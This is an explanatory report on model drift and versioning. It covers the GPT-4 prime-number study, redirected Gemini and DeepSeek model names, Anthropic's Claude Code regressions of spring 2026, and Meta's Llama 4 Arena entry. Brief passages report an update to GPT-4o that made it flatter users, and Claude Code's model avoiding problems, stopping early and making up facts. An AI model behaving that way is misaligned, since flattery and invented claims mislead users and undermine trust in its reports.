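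The score on a mixed test depends on two abilities. If $p$ is the share of primes in the test, $a$ the share of those primes that the model recognizes, and $b$ the share of composite (non-prime) numbers that it recognizes, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

In the first test $p$ was 1, so $b$ had no effect on the score, and the test did not measure performance on composite numbers. GPT-4 answered "yes" to 488 of the 500 numbers in March, for a score of 97.6%, and to 12 in June, for a score of 2.4%.

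The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. With equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%:

| Who or what answers | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |
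| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 was close to the second row. According to the breakdown in Chen and colleagues' revised paper, it labeled 499 of the composites and 488 of the primes as composite. It had therefore gone from almost always answering "prime" on the original test to almost always answering "composite".

Narayanan and Kapoor had run their own test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and were guessing, though they favored different answers. This contrasts with the March version's 84%, which looks like real skill because giving the same answer every time could not produce that score.

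The two results disagree because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any product with a factor below 30, so that a model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are easy to identify. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 11,401 (67%) end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime and about two-thirds of the composites right, scoring about 84% on the balanced test.

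That is almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. If it again classified 488 of the primes correctly, it must have classified 352 of the composites correctly, or 70%. The match suggests that it was relying on the last digit but does not prove it. The paper's examples also suggest this. For 16,450, the March version wrote that the number was even and stopped there. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 left a remainder, which is false, since 3 times 1,441 is 4,323.

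Researchers disagreed about whether the March version was doing any arithmetic. For 19997, it listed every prime up to 139 and said that none divided the number, but it showed no divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was only pretending to check. Chen and colleagues replied in the revision that they had inspected eight randomly chosen answers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. When they asked about 19997 again, the model went through the divisors one by one. Eight answers are too few to settle much, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the line between checking and pretending is unclear.

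In March, the step-by-step instruction raised GPT-4's score on the balanced test from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the model scored 51.0% without the instruction and 51.1% with it, because it no longer wrote out any steps. Its average answer to the original 500 questions had shrunk from 821 characters to about four, the length of "[No]".

GPT-3.5's improvement also had less to do with arithmetic than it seemed. In March it tended to write "[No]" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, but the researchers counted the "[No]" as its answer. By June it reasoned before answering.

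### Correct programs in the wrong wrapping

The fall from 52% to 10% on the programming problems had a simpler cause. The prompt asked for only code, but in June GPT-4 began to put three backticks before and after its programs, with the word "python" after the first three. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a box, but LeetCode tried to run them as part of the program and rejected it.

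The measure was flawed because it combined correctness with formatting, so a correct program with three extra marks counted the same as a wrong one. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not evaluated whether the code was correct, but this was not quite right, because LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the site's tests.

For the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again:

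| | Accepted as written | Accepted after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4's programs had, if anything, improved. It solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, up from 26 in March, though with so few problems some of that gain could be luck. But it had become worse at following the instruction to write only code.

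### Changed behavior or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that a model's behavior can change while its capabilities stay the same. A language model acquires most of its capabilities during pre-training, which takes months and is not repeated for an existing model. Companies then shape how the model responds through fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of further training. Because companies fine-tune regularly, Narayanan and Kapoor expected behavior to vary a good deal and capabilities to vary little. They argued that everything in the paper was consistent with this.

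Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that if OpenAI's newer fine-tuning data happened to contain fewer primes and more composites, the model's default answer to the prime-number questions could have moved from "yes" to "no" without any change in its ability to identify primes. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought that training GPT-4 to avoid offensive answers might also have made its answers about mathematics shorter. Both explanations were guesses, and OpenAI declined to comment on the study.

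The programming results support the objection well, because cleaning up the output showed that the ability was still there. A task that Chen and colleagues added in the revision also supports it. They asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in 500 short intervals. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because $1^2+3^2=10$ and $1^2+0^2=1$.

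With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The March version must have been doing some real calculation, because no fixed answer would have scored that high. Always answering "one" would have scored about 33%, since about a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number. Without the instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, so the newer version was no worse when neither wrote out its steps. The June version scored lower with the instruction because, unlike the March version, it mostly didn't work through the problem when asked.

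This does not prove that GPT-4 had kept the ability. To show that, someone would have had to find another prompt that got the June version to write out the steps and reach the right count. Narayanan and Kapoor say that fine-tuning can suppress a capability, and an outsider who cannot find the right prompt cannot tell a suppressed capability from a lost one. The data support only their more careful claim, that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. The study also contained no evidence for the rumor that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money. The company denied the rumor, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper was not suggesting it, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they did not know for sure whether there was any truth to it.

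Chen and colleagues' own explanation was that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with simple commands that required little knowledge. When GPT-4 was told to leave out "sorry" and "as an AI model", its success rate fell from 74% to 19%. On 20 writing constraints, such as describing machine learning using only words that end in "n", its success rate fell from 55% to 10%.

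Their most dramatic result requires the same caution as the one on prime numbers. When GPT-4 was asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, the researchers scored it as complying 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it wrote "[Yes]" instead of the March version's "[yes]". The researchers counted the capital letter as a failure, though most readers would have accepted either form.

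### Why a change of format still matters

If a company's software searches GPT-4's answer for the exact text "[yes]", it won't find a match in "[Yes]", and the company's product will stop working on the day the alias moves to the new version. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this part of the paper, writing that it is little comfort to frustrated users to learn that a capability still exists if they need new prompts to bring it out.

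Another of the added tasks showed such a failure, though here the update helped. Chen and colleagues used a ready-made program from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building software around language models. The program had a model search Wikipedia to answer questions that required several facts, and it expected every reply in a particular format. In March, GPT-4 matched the reference answer only 1.2% of the time. In one case it correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but it did not use the expected format, so the program returned an error message. By June, GPT-4's match rate had risen to 37.8%, while GPT-3.5's had fallen from 22.8% to 14.0%. A developer who chose GPT-3.5 for this program in March because it had scored higher would have had the weaker model by June.

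Such faults are hard to trace. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia who had built data tools on GPT, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behavior. When it changes without their knowledge, he said, the "whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving".

An average score can also hide changes that matter to individual users. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% in March to 82.1% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. A hospital that had checked the March version's answers to particular questions could not assume that the June version would give the same ones.

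Some of those differences could have been ordinary randomness, which the researchers limited by setting the temperature to 0.1. They measured the remaining randomness on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so the update changed far more answers than randomness did. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the same questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions.

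### A paper with two headlines

The paper that measured GPT-4's drift was later revised. In the first version, the summary described GPT-4 in March as "very good" at identifying primes, with 97.6% accuracy, and in June as "very poor", with 2.4%. The revised summary calls it "reasonable" at telling primes from composites in March, with 84%, and "poor" in June, with 51%. The title and the main conclusion, that a model's behavior can change substantially in a short time, stayed the same.

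Readers can trace this because arXiv, the website where the researchers posted the paper, keeps every version with its date. The old claim remains available beside its correction, much as in the as-was database that Thomson planned. Other websites often overwrite old text. OpenAI's announcement, for instance, is still dated June 13, but its main text now gives the retirement date that the company chose in July. The earlier retirement date appears only in a note at the top.

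Not every copy has been corrected. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, the summary of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* still gives 97.6% and 2.4%. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter version that the same researchers presented at a 2023 workshop, gives 84% and 51%. Price (2024) announced in *Journal Article* that the paper also appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2024. Someone who cites the paper by its title alone could mean either set of numbers.

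The critics could correct the first version quickly because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' responses, and OpenAI was still serving the March snapshot. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore test the snapshot on 500 new numbers. If OpenAI had retired it on June 27, Narayanan and Kapoor could still have seen that all the original numbers were prime, but they could not have tested how the March version handled composites.

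### Later measurements of drift

The 2023 study compared two points in time, and its most striking results came from tests whose scores depended heavily on wording and formatting. In *Is ChatGPT getting worse over time?*, a talk from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor described this as a general problem, in which a researcher trying to measure something about the model may end up measuring an effect of the prompt. Tests less sensitive to format may find much less drift. Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, another 2023 project, which recorded ChatGPT's answers automatically over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%.

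Later studies covered longer periods, 18 months in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, and measured the models' normal variation more closely. Chauvin and colleagues' single-letter test of GPT-4.1 tracked only output probabilities, without scoring answers as right or wrong. Once researchers know how much these probabilities normally fluctuate, a statistical test can detect a change in the model before anyone notices different answers. Such a test cannot determine whether the model has become better or worse at a customer's task, so developers still need tests like those of 2023, but with balanced questions and with formatting scored separately from correctness.

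## Redirected names and altered settings: changes since 2025

When OpenAI moved the name gpt-4 to a new snapshot in 2023, developers who preferred the old one could still request it by its date. In May 2025, Google removed that option for one of its Gemini models by redirecting the dated name to a newer model. DeepSeek has also released new weights under old names. Anthropic has shown that a product can get worse even when the weights stay the same.

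### Google redirects a dated name

In spring 2025, developers could reach Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, where the last digits stood for March 25. On May 6, Google announced an updated version in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025). Most of the post described the new model's strengths, such as building web pages and making fewer errors when calling outside software. Near the end, Kilpatrick added that the old version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)" at the same price, so developers did not need to do anything.

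Google announced the update the same day, so it was not silent, but developers had no advance warning and could easily miss the sentence about the redirect. Willison, in a blog post also called *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, describes rushing out a new release of a Gemini tool to add the new model name. Willison discovered only at the end of Google's post that the old name already reached the same model.

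Other developers found out when their software began to behave differently. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (H_Express and others, 2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, they reported slower answers, more invented facts and worse recall of long documents. Many of one company's internal tests were now failing. Another poster thought the new model followed instructions better. People who are unhappy with an update are more likely to post about it, so we can't conclude from the thread that the May model was worse overall. It may well have been better at web pages and worse at long documents.

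One poster noticed that the chart for a public benchmark of how well models recall long stories now gave the March and May preview models nearly identical scores. Both were lower than the 90% the March model had previously scored on texts of 120,000 tokens, which the poster considered a first for the industry. A free experimental version called gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 still had the high score. The poster's explanation was that requests using the March preview name had already been going to the May model. If so, anyone who used the chart to compare the two preview versions was comparing the May model with itself.

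The redirection seems not to have affected the experimental name. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) reports that on May 7, replies to requests using that name still gave the March version as their source. Google then paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro through that service, citing high demand, so developers could no longer reach the March model this way either.

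Some of them turned to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, which used the same model names. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the random seed, and compared the text, token probabilities and token counts from each name. On Vertex, the March and May preview names gave completely different results, while the March preview and March experimental names gave identical ones. They concluded that Vertex was still serving the original March model. The test is good evidence that Vertex had not redirected the March preview name, but proving that the model was the original would also require outputs saved before May 6 for comparison.

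If they were right, the same model name led to two different models on the same day, depending on which Google service a program used. A researcher who recorded only "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, May 2025" could not tell later which model had produced the results, even if no reseller was involved.

Developers also disagreed with Google about what the name meant. The date made it look like a snapshot, but "preview" is a common label for an unfinished product. Posters in the thread complained that Google had never said whether dated names were fixed. By late 2025, Google was more explicit in its documentation. It described stable models as ones that usually do not change, and promised at least two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model or moving a name ending in "latest" to a new version. The May redirection took effect the day it was announced, so it would not have met that standard.

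A month later, Google replaced the May version with one dated 06-05. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*, one developer reported being very happy with the May version for security work, which the June version had then broken. Another developer still wanted the March version back. Each version suited somebody best, so Google could not have satisfied everyone by keeping any single one.

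### DeepSeek's changing names

DeepSeek does not present most of its model names as fixed. Its documentation tells developers to use a name to reach "the latest version", and DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists what each name has led to:

| Name in the request | Date | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | April 24, 2026 | V4 Flash, preview release |
| | July 31 | V4 Flash, full release |
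| | September 10 | V4.1 Flash |
| deepseek-v4-pro | April 24 | V4 Pro, preview release |
| | August 13 | V4 Pro, full release |
| deepseek-flash | September 10 | V4.1 Flash |
| | October 17 | V4.1 Flash, updated |

These changes varied in size. In July, DeepSeek kept V4 Flash's size and architecture and repeated only the later stages of its training. V4.1 Flash, however, has a new architecture and can process images. A program that requested deepseek-v4-flash from April to September therefore got responses from three sets of weights, the last from a different generation of model.

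The October update shows how quickly a score can go out of date. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks through the command line, DeepSeek reported 31.2 for deepseek-flash in September and 42.3 in October. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the score without outside tools rose from 36.8 to 42.6. Both sets are correct for the models DeepSeek tested, but a buyer who finds the September scores under the name deepseek-flash will underestimate the current model.

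DeepSeek had planned a bigger change for V4 Pro, its more expensive model. In an email to customers, reproduced by lionkor (2026) in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, the company said that all V4 Pro requests would go to V4.1 Flash from noon Beijing time on September 14. DeepSeek wrote that the new model had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro in performance, cost and speed. Customers would have paid the lower Flash price. TechNode (2026) reported the plan on September 10.

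DeepSeek dropped the plan a day later, on September 11, according to IT之家's news story *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* ("DeepSeek will continue to provide the V4 Pro API service", 2026). DeepSeek said it was responding to user demand and would keep V4 Pro available after September 14 on the same billing terms.

Customers had objected even though the replacement was cheaper and, by DeepSeek's measurements, better. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes comments from two of them. One had validated a workflow on V4 Pro and did not want to start testing V4.1 Flash in a live product. The other ran educational software and had to repeat its content safety review whenever the model changed, because each version followed the safety instructions to a different degree.

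The reversal also left a confusing record. The change log's September 10 entry now contains the decision to keep V4 Pro, which DeepSeek did not announce until the next day. The AI Downside found the original plan in the change log on September 10, so DeepSeek must have rewritten the entry without changing its date. The launch notice from DeepSeek (2026) still contains the original plan. A reader who finds only the notice will think that deepseek-v4-pro has redirected to V4.1 Flash since September 14, while a reader who finds only the change log will not learn that DeepSeek planned the switch. A second entry dated September 11 would have avoided both problems.

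DeepSeek has also used a much more informative name. In December 2025 it offered an experimental model at an address ending in `v3.2_speciale_expires_on_20251215`, so users could see which version it was and when it would expire.

### Retirement and the preservation of old weights

A provider that no longer wants to run a model can make requests for it fail or send them to a successor. Anthropic makes them fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages in a model's life:

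- *Active:* Anthropic fully supports and recommends the model.
- *Legacy:* the model gets no more updates and may later be deprecated.
- *Deprecated:* existing customers can still use the model, new ones cannot, and Anthropic has set a retirement date.
- *Retired:* requests to the model fail.

Anthropic notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. When a request fails, a program that nobody has updated stops working, which is inconvenient. A redirected request is worse for the track record, because the new model's results are recorded under the old model's name and nothing alerts the person collecting them.

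OpenAI also retires its snapshots, so developers who rely on one eventually have to switch to another. At all these companies, even a fixed name works only for a limited time.

After a model is retired, outsiders can repeat an old test only if someone has kept the weights and is willing to run them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all the models it has publicly released, and of any it uses significantly inside the company from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also write a report that includes an interview with the model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) describes the first full use of this process, for a model retired on January 5, 2026.

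Preserving a retired model prevents its permanent loss but does not give researchers access to it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models in their studies, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. To repeat a test of a chatbot from 2025, Anthropic would also need the software used to serve it that year.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so its customers depend less on the company's promises. Anyone who downloaded V4.1 Flash when it came out in September can still run that version if they can afford the hardware for a 552-billion-parameter model.

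### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is an Anthropic product in which a Claude model reads, edits and runs a programmer's files. The software around the model decides which instructions it gets, how much of the earlier conversation it sees and how long it is asked to reason before it acts. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, traced the complaints to three changes in this surrounding software:

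| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted after a long pause | March 26 | April 10 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 |

None of the Claude Code problems affected customers who sent requests directly to the models. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models were not to blame. A test that sent requests directly to Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore have missed the problems, even though Claude Code was running the same weights.

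Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

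The March 26 change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. It also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour of inactivity, the cache has expired and the whole conversation has to be processed again at full cost. Anthropic meant to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning at every later step in the session. The model continued working with less and less information about why it had chosen its approach. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic thinks is why some users used up their usage allowances so quickly.

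The April 16 change added an instruction to the prompt to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A small drop is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves about 80% of a set of tasks, and a tester runs *n* tasks with the old prompt and another *n* with the new one. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

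$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad p=0.8.$$

With 500 tasks for each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a 3-point difference. The tester would need about 1,400 tasks with each prompt before a 3-point drop reached twice the standard error. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces the number needed, but a handful of small tests would probably still miss the drop.

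Code reviews, automated tests and trial use by Anthropic's staff all missed the reasoning bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Many of the staff were not using the public version of the product. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

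Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the complaints showed no consistent pattern. One programmer might have had trouble only after an hour's break, while another who never paused that long saw nothing wrong. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

### An outside audit of the session logs

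Claude Code deletes old session logs unless the user changes a setting. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, had kept the team's logs and so had better evidence than most users. On April 2, three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, Laurenzo posted an analysis of 6,852 session files. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) gives the main results.

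The analysis counted how many files the model read for each file it edited. A careful programmer usually looks at related files before changing one, and the model had been doing this less and less:

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 |

The model also rewrote whole files more often instead of making small changes, with such rewrites rising from 4.9% of its changes in the first period to 11.1% in late March. A colleague's script, which looked for phrases the model used when it tried to stop early or avoid a problem, triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that.

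These figures show that the model's behavior changed in this team's work, but Anthropic's three changes cannot explain all of it. Most of the drop in reading happened between February 13 and March 7, but Anthropic did not lower the reasoning effort until March 4. The deletion bug began after the last period in the table.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, offered another possible cause in a reply to Laurenzo. On February 9, Claude Code had introduced Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model adjusts how long it reasons. The "good" period in the table falls mostly before that date, so if Laurenzo's team switched to the new model at once, part of the drop is a difference between two openly named models. The team's work had also changed. It gave about as many instructions in March as in February but ran many more sessions in parallel, and its requests to the model rose 80-fold.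 Laurenzo attributed much of that rise to the model's wasted effort.

The audit's estimate that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February is less direct. Where the reasoning text was available, its length had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of a coded signature attached to it, across 7,146 samples. Laurenzo used signature length to estimate reasoning length where the text was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis, so the counts are worth rechecking.

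Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic also stopped including the reasoning text in the logs. Cherny said this changed only what users could see, not how much the model reasoned. Even if that is true, the change removed evidence that customers could have used to check the company's account, just as they were beginning to doubt it.

Cherny later described another problem on Hacker News, commenting as bcherny. In transcripts from a user whose every request had asked for high effort, the model had done no reasoning in the steps where it made up facts, while the steps with a lot of reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and said that Anthropic was investigating. The company's April explanation does not list this problem. Even a record of the user's effort setting would be incomplete, because the same setting could produce very different amounts of reasoning from one step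 to the next.

When someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said no. The deletion bug had probably been active for more than a week by then. He may have answered honestly, since Anthropic had not yet found the bug, but customers who relied on his answer would have been misled. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

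### Earlier faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 had new weights, but it passed OpenAI's tests in much the same way. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began to restore the earlier version on April 28.

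*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes server faults from that August and September. The models' weights did not change during this time. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Users whose requests went to the wrong servers were likely to be sent there again, so some had repeated trouble while others had none. The second fault, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in software that helps choose the next token, and it could drop the most probable one.

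### Why providers keep changing their systems

The most common reason is cost. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. Off-peak, DeepSeek charges 4 yuan per million output tokens for Flash, compared with 13.5 yuan for V4 Pro. Keeping old models available is also expensive because each one needs hardware that newer models could use, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring models.

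Many customers suspect that limited hardware explains more than companies admit. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users speculated Anthropic had weakened Claude Code to free up computing power for its next models. Anthropic denied that the lower effort setting had anything to do with this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company also told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". The two statements are compatible, and Anthropic's account of the frozen screens is plausible, but customers cannot verify a company's motives from its product's behavior.

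Providers also have to fix faults and dangerous behavior quickly. A six-month ban on changing a model would have left ChatGPT's users with the flattering version of GPT-4o until October 2025. OpenAI could replace that version within days only because it still had the previous one.

Most of the customers quoted here wanted to know when something changed and to test the new version before it replaced the old one. They were not asking providers to stop improving their models. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said it felt deceptive to publish benchmark results and then change the system prompt, and asked Anthropic to at least tell users. DeepSeek's reversal suggests that providers could fund an old version by letting customers who want it keep paying the higher price. That works while enough customers are willing to pay, but it does not help a researcher who needs an unpopular model for a single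 experiment two years later.

### What a version identifier must cover

In each of these cases, customers had a name for what they were using, but the name left out the part that changed:

| Case | What changed | What the record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Weights, apparently on only one of two services | Exact weights and the service used |
| Claude servers, August 2025 | Routing and sampling software | Server configuration for each answer |
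| Claude Code, March 4 | Default effort | Effort requested and reasoning actually done |
| Claude Code, March 26 | Earlier text sent to the model | Version of the surrounding software |
| Claude Code, April 16 | System prompt | Version of the prompt |
| deepseek-flash, October 2026 | Weights | Exact weights |

Separate identifiers for the weights, prompt, settings and software would be more useful than one number that changes whenever any part of the system does. A researcher studying the weights of Opus 4.6 could ignore a new Claude Code prompt, while a company that used Claude Code would know to repeat its tests. A single number would be simpler, but a busy provider might change something every day, and a benchmark score would then apply to a version that existed for a few hours.

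Each answer has to come with these identifiers, because two customers can reach different systems at the same moment. An answer may also need several sets if more than one model worked on it. InfoQ describes complaints that Claude Code was passing some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model, and that users could see this only by turning on detailed logs. In that case, a result recorded as Opus's work might be partly Haiku's.

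A provider can identify a prompt without publishing it, for example by numbering each version. After the April 20 repair, a user claimed that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which does not match the wording Anthropic said it had removed, so both may have been right. Version numbers would have shown that the prompt had changed, but only the text could show which instructions remained.

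The provider must also never reuse an identifier, as Google did when it sent requests for the March model to the May one, and it should issue a new identifier for every change, including those it considers harmless. Anthropic did not know on March 26 that its update contained a bug, so it could not have warned users about it. But if each answer had been labeled with the software version that produced it, users could have compared sessions from before and after the update and found that the forgetfulness began with it.

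## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private tests

Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic changed systems that customers were already using, but a company can also distort a model's record before release by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score. The clearest evidence comes from Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place there with a customized version that nobody could download. Researchers then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch.

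### How Arena turns votes into scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the site in May 2023 as a research project. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each contest a battle.

The share of battles a model wins would be a poor score, because a model that had faced only weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead gives every model a rating *R*, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. On Arena's scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

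$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win about 64% of the time. The 400 and the 10 are conventions from chess, and both appear in a copy of Arena's older scoring code on Hugging Face. Arena describes its scaling as purely cosmetic. Adding 50 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

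The software computes the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If there were only two models and A won 640 of 1,000 battles, A would be rated 100 points above B. With hundreds of models, the software solves for all the ratings together, and it can use shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

The site originally used Elo ratings, which chess organizations update after every game so that recent games count for more, which suits players who improve. In a 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS, the group then running the site, explained that it was switching to Bradley–Terry because most language models stay the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS added that models on companies' own servers might change without notice.

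The new method therefore requires each name to refer to one fixed model. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would win 57% of the time. LMSYS cautioned that its voters might have changed over the summer and that the March version had not faced the newest models. LMSYS then put the March version back on the site, and that version was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

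Ratings also contain chance error, because only so many people vote. Suppose a model fights *n* battles against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, with no ties. The standard error of its rating, in points, is then about

$$\sigma\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. A sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the documentation for its current scoring software, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1124 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1118 to 1131. The interval for the March preview of the same model is much wider, from 1082 to 1114, presumably because fewer people had voted on it.

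### The Maverick that Meta listed

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Its announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, the larger of the two downloadable models. The announcement said the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but readers could easily mistake it for the score of the released model.

Willison (2025) reproduced Arena's response on April 8. Arena said Meta had not made it clear enough that it had tuned the entry, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to give answers that people like. It also said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site.

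The released version entered the leaderboard later in April in 32nd place, more than 100 points below the experimental version. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Arena's voters would have preferred the experimental version at least 64% of the time.

The record was misleading because an experimental version of Maverick had earned the 1417 points, and a developer who chose Maverick for that score got a different model. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, and nobody had edited an old score. Arena at least kept the two versions separate afterwards, and the experimental one still has its own entry, in ninth place, in the sample ranking from LMArena.

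### Counting the private variants

A few weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described how much testing had been done privately. The paper combined records covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers.

The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. A competitor has an interest in finding fault, so the paper's claims deserve a closer check than usual. Another author, Sayash Kapoor, had criticized the 2023 GPT-4 study. Cohere's researchers had contacted Arena in November 2024 because their model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. In those discussions they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

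Arena leaves private battles out of the data it releases, so the researchers had to find the variants themselves. Between January and March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It asked the unnamed models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

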